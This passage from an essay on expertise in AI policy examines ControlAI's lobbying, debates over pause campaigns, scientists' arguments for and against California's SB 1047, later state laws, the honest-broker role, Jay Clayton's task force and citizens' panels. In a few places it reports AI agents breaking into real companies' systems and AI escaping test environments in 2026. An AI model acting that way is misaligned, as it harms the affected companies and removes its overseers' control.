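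His organisation, ControlAI, has spent much of its effort on briefings. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez says she met more than 70 British parliamentarians as a policy adviser for the group between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. Just over a third were MPs, about as many sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In the United States, ControlAI says it has briefed over 100 members of Congress and staff since mid-2025.

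The British campaign had clear results. A bill ControlAI drafted reached Parliament, and more than 70 legislators signed a letter in its favour. It is harder to say how far the briefings caused this, because AI agents had by then broken into real companies' systems, and Jacob Coxon had resigned from Anthropic three days before the date of the letter. A proper test would compare the legislators ControlAI briefed with similar ones it had not approached.

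ControlAI's success with legislators also doesn't show that it is right. If one organisation briefs 70 people and they all accept its claims, they are much like the signatory in the table who repeats the first assessor. A legislator's support would be more informative if she invited a sceptical researcher to respond to the briefing before she signed.

### Objections to campaigning, and the campaigners' replies

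Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, raised several objections in his conversation with Elmore. He shared her fear of advanced AI, and by the end he thought a pause would be better than no pause. He doubted whether campaigning for one would improve matters.

He disliked slogans because they are usually too simple to be true. At a protest outside Meta's building in San Francisco, he had carried a sign that read "Careful Now", one of the few messages he could think of that he fully believed and that would fit on a sign. He thought many policies had at least a 20 percent chance of making things worse, so shouting for one felt "almost dishonest". Elmore answered that a slogan can be correct without being specific. A campaigner can push in a direction without knowing the best mechanism, and people who hear "Pause AI" mainly learn that AI may be dangerous and that stopping is possible.

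This defends a short warning well, but a short policy less well. Miles worried that listeners would take "Pause AI" to include narrow systems that could save lives. Elmore replied that she did mean to pause both development and deployment. The slogan had concealed a disagreement between two people who knew the subject well. Legislators eventually have to choose a meaning, and Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the American sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits their bill would ban. People who signed a 30-word statement on superintelligence did not thereby endorse a rule about 10²⁵ operations or prison terms of up to 20 years.

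A broad campaign also collects bad arguments. Miles pointed out that an opponent who hears three arguments can answer the weakest and appear to win. He wanted to keep superintelligence separate from general complaints about technology, many of which had turned out to be wrong. Elmore agreed that mixing them could weaken an argument but was not sure that it weakened a campaign, because people have many reasons to want a pause, including fear for their jobs. In his note on the 2025 statement, for example, Gordon-Levitt complained about AI that would "turn us all into slop junkies" and make money from advertisements, which has little to do with whether anyone could control a superintelligence. Rebutting that complaint does not answer Russell's argument, and listeners can notice the difference.

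Miles worried most about how campaigning changes the campaigner. He compared careful thinking to making semiconductors in a clean room and politics to mud wrestling. He thought that people who argue to win start to express more confidence than they have, and then come to feel that confident. Elmore thought this fear of contamination was excessive. She said that people can switch between ways of speaking, and that nobody was sliding into protest because it was easy or fun, since she had mostly received hostility and unwanted advice.

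That shows she was sincere, but sincere people can become overconfident. Some evidence supports Miles's side. Miotti is far too certain that a slowdown would do nothing. The *Cheat Sheet*, which Torres made with material from ControlAI and PauseAI, advises citizens to try new arguments on legislators' staff, who are candid about "what works and what doesn't". This selects for persuasive arguments, which may not be sound. A listener can guard against overconfidence by asking a campaigner what would change her mind, or what she thinks is most likely to be wrong with her proposal.

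Miles also suspected that people were in no hurry for advanced AI because they did not realise what it could do for them. Elmore replied that the right trade-off between risk and benefit is subjective, that most people are cautious about stakes of this size, and that a pause would delay the benefits without giving them up for good. Her answer is strong if pauses end. But if a pause lasted for decades, as she thought it might, some people would die of diseases that AI could have helped to cure, and a fair poll would include that information.

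Finally, a campaign may backfire. Miles found it hard to warn people about powerful AI without also advertising that powerful AI was possible. Elmore thought a protest was safer than an essay, because anyone who sees a protest understands at once that the protesters find something unacceptable. Even so, some of her audience misread a message she had thought very simple, that Meta should not release its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). Someone on Twitter implied that the message was racist towards foreign companies.

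Backlash can also be partisan, as when voters reject an idea because the other party has adopted it. The organisers of the 2025 statement tried to prevent this by recruiting both Bannon and Rice. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80 percent of Republicans, wanted to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slowed development. That suggests the campaign had not made the subject partisan among voters by late 2026. President Trump nevertheless opposed binding rules, and supporting safety rules is a much weaker position than supporting a ban.

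### Sceptics who are not specialists

The same distinctions apply to people who dismiss the danger. Ryan Calo, a law professor who specialises in AI, criticised the one-sentence extinction statement in the magazine Undark in 2023. He called the risk "low" and saw no obvious path from the models of the time to an AI that could form a hostile intent or get around every effort to contain it. His claim is about future technology, so it should be discounted as much as Fry's. The escapes from test environments in 2026 count somewhat against it, although poor security may explain them and they do not demonstrate hostile intent.

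Calo knows more about policy. He argued that attention and money are limited, and that focusing on extinction would come at the expense of people whom AI already harms through bias, surveillance and lost work. Because he is a legal scholar, that argument deserves to be taken seriously. He also predicted that efforts to prevent extinction would amount to vague white papers, workshops and donations to computer science laboratories, which would suit the companies. Three years later, legislators in two countries had introduced bills to outlaw what many of those companies say they are trying to build. Neither bill had become law, which Calo could fairly cite in defence of his prediction.

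A reply to Miotti in the magazine Persuasion relies more openly on experience. Its author recalls a career that began near the start of the computer revolution and argues that AI that writes programs is only the latest step in a long series of easier programming languages. Someone who watched those languages develop can explain them well. But he also says that users can now inspect a chatbot's "internal deliberations" by clicking to see its reasoning. Researchers who study trained networks would have to determine whether that text faithfully reports what the model computed, which can't be settled by decades of experience writing software.

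Readers can assess other parts of his case without credentials. He suggests replacing "destroy humanity" with "save humanity" and noticing how much more plausible the sentence becomes, since AI might help to design vaccines or deflect asteroids. Those benefits are a reason to think hard before banning anything, but they do not make the danger small. He adds that nearly all processes of improvement level off. Alexander agrees, but does not expect this to happen below human level.

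Non-specialists who are sceptical of AI risk also add no evidence when they repeat an expert's opinion, as when a columnist says that AI is harmless because LeCun thinks so. They do have the same right as the signatories to say which risks they accept. Someone with an incurable disease might want faster AI research despite a 5 percent chance of catastrophe, and a government that asks for public buy-in should count her preference equally with Prince Harry's. Neither preference is evidence about whether 5 percent is the right figure, so the government should look for that evidence elsewhere.

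## California's AI safety bill: when AI scientists judge policy

In 2024, some of the most accomplished AI researchers campaigned for and against California's AI safety bill, and politicians quoted them on what the law would do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported it. Yann LeCun, Andrew Ng and Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist whom journalists call the "godmother of AI", opposed it.

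### What the bill required

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. The final text, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing power, and to versions of them that someone had spent over $10 million modifying. It aimed to prevent "critical harm", which included mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The term also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure or from crimes that a model committed with little human supervision, as well as other harms of comparable severity.

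Before training such a model, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. Before release, it would have had to test whether the model could cause critical harm and keep records detailed enough for outsiders to repeat the tests. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk. Independent auditors would have checked compliance every year from 2026, and developers would have had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's Attorney General. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30 percent for later violations.

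The bill also created a nine-member board to approve yearly updates to the computing thresholds. The bill reserved seats for specialists in AI safety, weapons, and infrastructure cybersecurity, for two academics with AI expertise, and for one member each from the AI industry and the open-source community. The Senate Rules Committee could appoint anyone to the other two seats. The bill reserved no seat for an economist, a lawyer or a former regulator.

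### Sorting the scientists' arguments

In *'The Godmother of AI' says California's well-intended AI bill will harm…*, Li (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers and cripple university research. A day later, on 7 August, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation in *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, was the only signatory who was not a computer scientist. The following week, Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*. Ng (2024) attacked an early draft in a newsletter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, and a later version in Time. LeCun argued mostly on social media, and The Nation (2024) and VentureBeat reported his remarks.

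| Argument | Who made it | Which of the five questions | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers do not agree on how to protect models or what harms they might cause | Ng | What AI systems do now | AI research |
| The bill's supporters overestimate near-term progress | LeCun | What they will be able to do | AI research and forecasting |
| Severe risks are likely enough to justify tests, and could emerge within years | Bengio and colleagues | How likely severe harm is | AI safety research, security, biology |
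| Developers would be liable for misuse they cannot foresee | Li | What the policy would change | Law |
| A compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source work | Li | What the policy would change | Law, and knowledge of open-source work |
| Companies would need armies of lawyers | Ng | What the policy would change | Compliance costs |
| Start-ups would die without open models | LeCun | What the policy would change | Economics and investment |
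| Large companies would not leave California | Bengio and colleagues | What the policy would change | Law and economics |
| Voters should decide how much risk from open models to accept | Bengio | What risk is acceptable | No training settles it |

Five of the nine arguments are predictions about the bill's effects, and AI research is little help in judging most of them. Yet Bengio and colleagues introduced themselves as "some of the experts who understand these systems most", and the headline of Li's article used her nickname, "the Godmother of AI".

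LeCun stayed closest to his own field. In September Hinton endorsed a letter in which more than 100 current and former staff of AI companies asked the governor to sign the bill. LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, because they were inexperienced and underestimated how hard the next steps would be. His research is relevant to that question, but he worked for Meta, which released open models and had an interest in the outcome. Bengio, Hinton and their colleagues had predicted in a separate letter that rejecting the bill's basic measures would look like an even clearer mistake within a year. Developers did release much more capable systems in that year, but better support for the warning came nearly two years later, when AI agents broke into real companies' computers.

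Ng's best argument was also technical. The early draft required developers to analyse the harms their models might enable and to take "appropriate" precautions against sophisticated attackers. Ng objected that even leading researchers were unsure what those harms were or which precautions worked. *Technical Research and Talent is Needed for Effective AI Governance* (Reuel, Soder et al., 2024), a survey of the technical tools that AI regulations depend on, supports him. It cites a review of safety tests which found that no tests yet existed for many kinds of risk. Legislators needed people with technical knowledge to tell them this, but the lack of tests does not show that they should have rejected the bill, since a legal duty to test may push companies to develop better ones.

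### What the text said

Some of the dispute was about what the bill meant, which anyone could check by reading it. Li wrote that every model above the threshold would need a "kill switch", and that programmers would be much more reluctant to write code and work together if they feared losing the open models they built on. The final bill's definition of a shutdown covers only models the developer controls, so it would not have applied to a copy on a student's computer. Bengio pointed out this exception nine days after Li's article. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), Wiener had accepted amendments of this kind in response to the open-source community.

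Li and Ng also suggested that developers would have to foresee or prevent every misuse. Ng compared this to holding the maker of an electric motor responsible for a guided bomb. Gary Marcus, in *Dear Fei-Fei*, correctly replied that the bill covered a short list of very serious harms and required only reasonable safeguards. Ng, who admitted that he was not a lawyer, made a fair legal point when he wrote that nobody could be sure what a jury would later consider reasonable. That uncertainty is common, because courts apply the same standard to doctors and car makers.

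The opponents had a stronger argument about open models than about the kill switch. A company cannot recall a model's weights after publishing them, but the bill would have required it to take reasonable care to stop copies and many modified versions from causing critical harm, even those it no longer controlled. A cautious company might have kept its most capable models closed. Bengio accepted that compliance would not be trivial for very advanced open models. He thought that was right, because people were already using one open model to generate child sexual abuse images on a massive scale and nobody could withdraw it. The *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* similarly noted that researchers in other fields sometimes decide a project is too dangerous to pursue.

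LeCun predicted that start-ups would "just die", but that depended on how many needed open models that cost over 100 million dollars to train, and on whether cheaper ones would do. He is an authority on how such models work, but an investor or an economist would be better placed to answer these questions. The supporters' letter made a stronger case about companies leaving California, since the law would have covered any developer doing business there, wherever it was based. But the letter did not address the possibility that a company could stay and still delay or withhold a model.

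Anthropic gave some of the best evidence about the bill's costs. It opposed an early version but, after amendments, judged that the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs. Anthropic had reason to estimate the cost of compliance because it would have had to pay it, though smaller developers may find the same rules harder to afford.

Politicians invoked the scientists' authority. Fortune (2024) reported that Li had the support of eight members of Congress, who urged a veto, and of Nancy Pelosi, who called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed". If they relied on Li's judgement of how the bill would affect start-ups, their agreement added no evidence on that point. A letter published by the House Science Committee Democrats cited a paper arguing that language models' apparently sudden new abilities are a statistical illusion. The paper is relevant, but a model whose abilities grow smoothly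 can still become dangerous. On the other side, more than 125 actors, directors and musicians asked the governor to sign the bill, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). They had as much right as anyone to say what risk they accepted, but no special knowledge of the bill's costs.

### The veto and the laws that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that the bill selected models by size and cost, when a small specialised model might be just as dangerous, and regardless of whether they were used for risky purposes. He was right that cheap models would have stayed outside the law. A state agency could have changed the computing threshold every year, with the board's approval,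 but it could not have lowered the minimum cost of 100 million dollars.

Newsom also wanted regulation to rest on "empirical evidence and science", including an analysis of how AI capabilities were developing. Such an analysis would help establish what AI systems can do now and will be able to do, but not how much an audit costs or whether investors would leave. TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill* reports that Wiener called the veto a setback for everyone who believes in oversight of massive corporations.

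Newsom asked for advice from a group of experts led by Li, Berkeley computer science dean Jennifer Tour Chayes, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice who headed the Carnegie Endowment. The group's *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, published in June 2025, recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices, that the state protect whistleblowers and collect incident reports, and that outsiders test models. SB 1047 had contained versions of all these ideas. Li had opposed the bill but not most of its aims, and anyone who had cited her as an expert against AI regulation had misunderstood her.

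Wiener used the group's work in a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and 100 million dollars | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations with annual revenue over 500 million dollars |
| Safety plan | Required, with a duty of reasonable care | Required; the developer must publish it and follow it |
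| Release of a model that poses an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No ban |
| Ability to shut models down | Required | Not required |
| Independent audits | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of computing costs, then 30 percent | 1 million dollars per violation |

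SB 53 still selects models by computing power, despite Newsom's objection to that method. It differs from the 2024 bill mainly in that it requires companies to disclose what they do and drops the duties that opponents had called unworkable. Nobody can check most of the 2024 predictions, because that bill never took effect. Policy competence is generally hard to judge for this reason, since people who help stop a law can't find out whether it would have worked.

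In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which concern the auditing that SB 53 had left out. Hinton, Bengio and colleagues had called the 2025 version of SB 813 the "most responsive, well-designed model yet" in a letter. Under that version, private bodies approved by the state would have certified AI models, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar who also signed the letter, knew more than Hinton about how such protection changes companies' behaviour, but she had a stake in the approach because she had long advocated something similar.

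AB 1405 began in 2025 as a plan for a public register of AI auditors, with rules against conflicts of interest. A register lets people check who an auditor is and complain about bad work, but enrolling does not show that the auditor can find a dangerous fault in a model. That takes technical skill and an accountant's habit of doubting what the client says. SB 1047 would also have left the question of auditors' competence for later, because it required them to follow best practice and regulations that a state agency had not yet written.

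### The components of policy competence

SB 1047 shows that policy competence is really several skills, and people usually learn them in different careers.

| Skill | Who tends to have it | A problem it would reveal in SB 1047 |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting law | Legislative lawyers, judges | Whether the bill covers a cheaply modified copy of a model |
| Estimating costs | Economists, compliance staff | What an annual audit would cost, and who would end up paying |
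| Foreseeing evasion | Prosecutors, tax inspectors, security specialists | How a developer might stay just below the threshold |
| Running an agency | Former regulators, senior civil servants | Whether the state could hire people able to revise the threshold every year |
| Weighing interests | Legislators, mediators | How to balance users of open models against people whom those models might harm |

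The bill did have a drafting problem. It made developers responsible for certain "derivatives" of their models, but it counted a fine-tuned copy (one that someone has trained further on extra data) as a derivative only if the extra training cost more than 10 million dollars. Read literally, that leaves out cheaper fine-tuning, which is a common way to remove a model's safeguards. The drafters probably meant the original developer to be responsible for such copies, and a court might have found another basis for that in the text. A careful lawyer might notice this gap quickly, but long experience with neural networks would not help.

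Evasion is a similar case. The developer would have estimated its own training costs. It might have spent 90 million dollars on a model, called that version finished, spent another 90 million on further training, and argued that neither stage exceeded the bill's cost threshold. A tax inspector would expect this tactic, and an AI researcher could then say whether the two stages were technically one training run.

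People can learn these skills late in their careers. An AI researcher who spends years with legislators may gain interactional expertise in law, though a Turing Award is not evidence of that expertise. A regulator may similarly gain interactional expertise in AI.

### Acceptable risk and the honest broker

Weighing interests differs from the other skills because a legislator can do it well and still reach a conclusion that other reasonable people reject. Suppose a rule costs $200 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people from 1 percent to 0.8 percent. On average, it saves two lives a year, at $100 million each. If it instead cuts the chance from 10 percent to 5 percent, it saves 50 lives a year, at $4 million each. US federal agencies usually value preventing one death at a little over $10 million, so the rule would pass their test only on the second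 estimate.

Specialists can help decide which estimate is more accurate, but they cannot tell from their training whether 10 million dollars is the right value for a life, or whether companies should be allowed to expose people to a danger when those people gain little from it. Two experts who agree on every figure may therefore disagree about the rule. Consistent with this view, Bengio wrote in his reply to Li that the public should decide democratically how to balance risks and benefits, although he also urged legislators to choose a particular law.

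In *The Honest Broker* (2007), the political scientist Roger Pielke describes four roles for a scientist in politics. A pure scientist publishes results and takes no part in decisions. A science arbiter answers decision-makers' factual questions. An issue advocate argues for one option. An honest broker sets out the available options and their likely consequences, so that the decision-maker has more choice. Pielke accepts open advocacy as a normal part of democracy but objects to stealth advocacy, in which scientists present a political preference as if it followed from the science alone.

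Most of the researchers who fought over SB 1047 were open advocates. But the supporters' letter came close to the fault Pielke describes when its signatories cited their understanding of AI systems to say that the risks made safety tests "necessary". Their understanding could support an estimate of the risk, but whether that risk justified this rule also depended on costs and values. Li, who opposed the bill, did the same when she presented predictions about investment and liability with a scientist's authority.

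Newsom's working group was closer to an honest broker. Its members came from different disciplines, compared AI with earlier cases such as tobacco and the internet, and took no position on any particular bill. Pielke expects committees to do this job better than individuals, who rarely know enough about every option. But a committee still makes part of the choice when it decides which options to consider, for example if it compares disclosure rules with audits but leaves out a ban or the option of doing nothing.

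### Too much deference to technologists, or too little technical skill

People who study AI policy complain both that governments listen to technologists too much and that governments employ too few of them. Mittelsteadt (2023), himself a computer scientist, makes the first complaint in *The Crisis of Technical Deference in AI Policy*. By his count, 22 of the 26 members of the White House's AI advisory committee had technical or Silicon Valley backgrounds.

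Mittelsteadt's best example is a task force that Congress created in 2020 to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers. The plan was supposed to help people outside the big companies who could not afford enough computing power. Congress required all 12 leaders to be technical experts. Their 104-page final report explained in detail how to run the resource but spent only two paragraphs on the economic problem it was meant to solve. Mittelsteadt cites market research suggesting that computing costs are usually not a serious barrier to new firms. Others would dispute that, including Li, who says universities are badly short of computing power. Mittelsteadt argues that the task force should have investigated this but lacked the economists to do it. SB 1047 proposed a similar public computing cluster for California.

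In 2023 the British government was recruiting technical experts to manage the dangers of advanced AI. Shannon Vallor and Ewa Luger responded, in the Edinburgh Futures Institute's *A shrinking path to safety*, with examples from the history of safety in other industries. They wrote that car engineers had once designed seat belts and crash-test dummies for the average man, so women died in crashes at much higher rates. Pulse oximeters, which measure oxygen in the blood, often failed to detect dangerously low levels in darker-skinned patients during the COVID pandemic. A safe laboratory for dangerous germs requires someone who knows what mistakes tired people make.

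These cases show that skilled engineers can overlook people unlike those they had in mind, but the British government had few technical staff and may still have been right to recruit them first. Vallor and Luger also direct a programme that funds research across disciplines, so they have an interest in the conclusion. Their question about who decides whether a harm is "significant" is still fair, and machine learning researchers have no special expertise in answering it.

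Reuel and colleagues make the opposite complaint. They compared AI rules in the EU, the United States and China with the tools available to carry them out. The EU and the United States required developers to tell the government about very large training runs, but officials had no way to check whether a company was secretly conducting one. Rules against bias assumed a technical definition of fairness that nobody had agreed on. The paper argues that governments need technical staff to set priorities, turn general aims into precise requirements and check compliance. Without such staff, governments may write badly designed rules that burden small developers but do not improve safety.

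The two complaints are compatible. Mittelsteadt wants more technical staff, citing a survey in which 87 percent of federal leaders said their agencies had significant gaps in AI resources. Reuel and colleagues reject purely technical solutions and want lawyers and social scientists involved. A government can easily make both mistakes by asking famous scientists which law to pass and then employing nobody who can interpret a company's test results. SB 1047 carried that risk because the Attorney General would have had to judge whether a developer had tested its model with reasonable care.

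More recent events suggest that technical capacity in government is also fragile. SB 1047 would have required developers to consider guidance from the US AI Safety Institute, and Newsom's veto message cited the institute's work as an example of an evidence-based approach. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities. A state that relies on federal experts can lose them after a national election, in which its own voters are a minority.

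### Jay Clayton and the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 President Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force". The force coordinates the federal government's work on AI and has 120 days, until early February 2027, to report on AI's risks and opportunities.

Clayton spent more than two decades at the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, where he helped establish the cybersecurity practice. He then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. The Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* reports that the commission brought more than 2,300 enforcement actions in his time there. He was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. The other three members Trump named, who also trained as lawyers, are the head of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the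 director of the government's personnel office.

ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) and the Financial Express both note that Clayton has no background in the tech industry. KUNR's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (2026) says it is unclear what the appointment means for AI companies. Clayton's predecessor, David Sacks, was a technology investor. Shortly before Clayton's appointment, Sacks supported the idea of a slowdown but told company leaders to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission".

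Few AI researchers could match Clayton's experience of drafting rules, enforcing them and running an agency. In an interview quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*, he said existing consumer protection and product liability laws could deal with harms from AI. He is well qualified to say what those laws cover. But they work mainly by making companies pay after someone is hurt, so whether they are enough depends on how bad the worst harms could be, and he has to rely on other people to judge that.

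He also rejected a pause in developing more advanced AI, because other countries would continue. As head of the intelligence agencies, he may know more than most people about foreign AI programmes. He told the *Wall Street Journal* that the risk of not being first was high. But he would again need technical advice to compare that risk with the danger of the technology itself. AFP reports that Sacks and Nvidia's Jensen Huang continue to advise the president on AI, and Huang has a large financial interest in whether development continues.

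Clayton compared the force's task to aviation, where the government "promoted both aviation and safety at the same time". The United States has had mixed results from giving one agency both tasks. The Atomic Energy Commission had both for reactors, and it discouraged its own specialists from voicing doubts. In 1996, after a fatal crash, Congress removed the duty to promote the industry from the Federal Aviation Administration's mandate. The force's charter already includes preventing excessive regulation, and the force reports to a president who has opposed binding rules. Those conditions will make it difficult for Clayton to act as an honest broker, however competent he is.

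### Asking randomly selected citizens

Trump told the force to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups. Such groups choose their own spokespeople, who may have stronger views than the people they speak for. A citizens' panel avoids this by using a lottery. The organisers invite people at random, then choose members from those who accept so that the panel resembles the population in traits such as age, sex and education. Over several days the members question experts with opposing views, discuss what they have heard and vote.

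*Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making* (van der Veer and colleagues, 2021) describes two juries in England, each made up of 18 people who met for five days. The jurors had to choose between AI systems that were more accurate and systems that could better explain their decisions. They preferred accuracy for two medical uses, but for recruitment and criminal justice they gave explanations at least as much weight. The jurors needed specialists to tell them how much accuracy they would lose by choosing the systems that explained themselves better. The choice itself was a matter of values, and it varied with who would bear the consequences of a mistake.

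Larger trials show that panels change opinions. In 2019 the organisers of America in One Room brought 523 randomly selected American voters together for a long weekend with experts and briefing papers. *Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports that, compared with a control group that did not attend, Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on most of the proposals that had divided them most sharply. In Oregon, panels of about two dozen voters study a ballot measure and write a one-page statement for the official voters' guide. Gastil, Knobloch and colleagues (2018) found that people who read such a statement on a 2010 sentencing measure, which passed, knew more about the measure and were less likely to support it than people who had not read the statement.

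None of these trials shows that panels make better forecasts. A juror asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe is still in the position of Goldman's novice, listening to experts who contradict each other, though she has several days to question them and other jurors to notice what she misses. The organisers also choose the experts. A panel that heard only Hinton and Bengio would probably reach a different verdict on open models from one that heard only LeCun and Ng. Even a panel that heard all four would need an economist to assess the effects on the start-ups.
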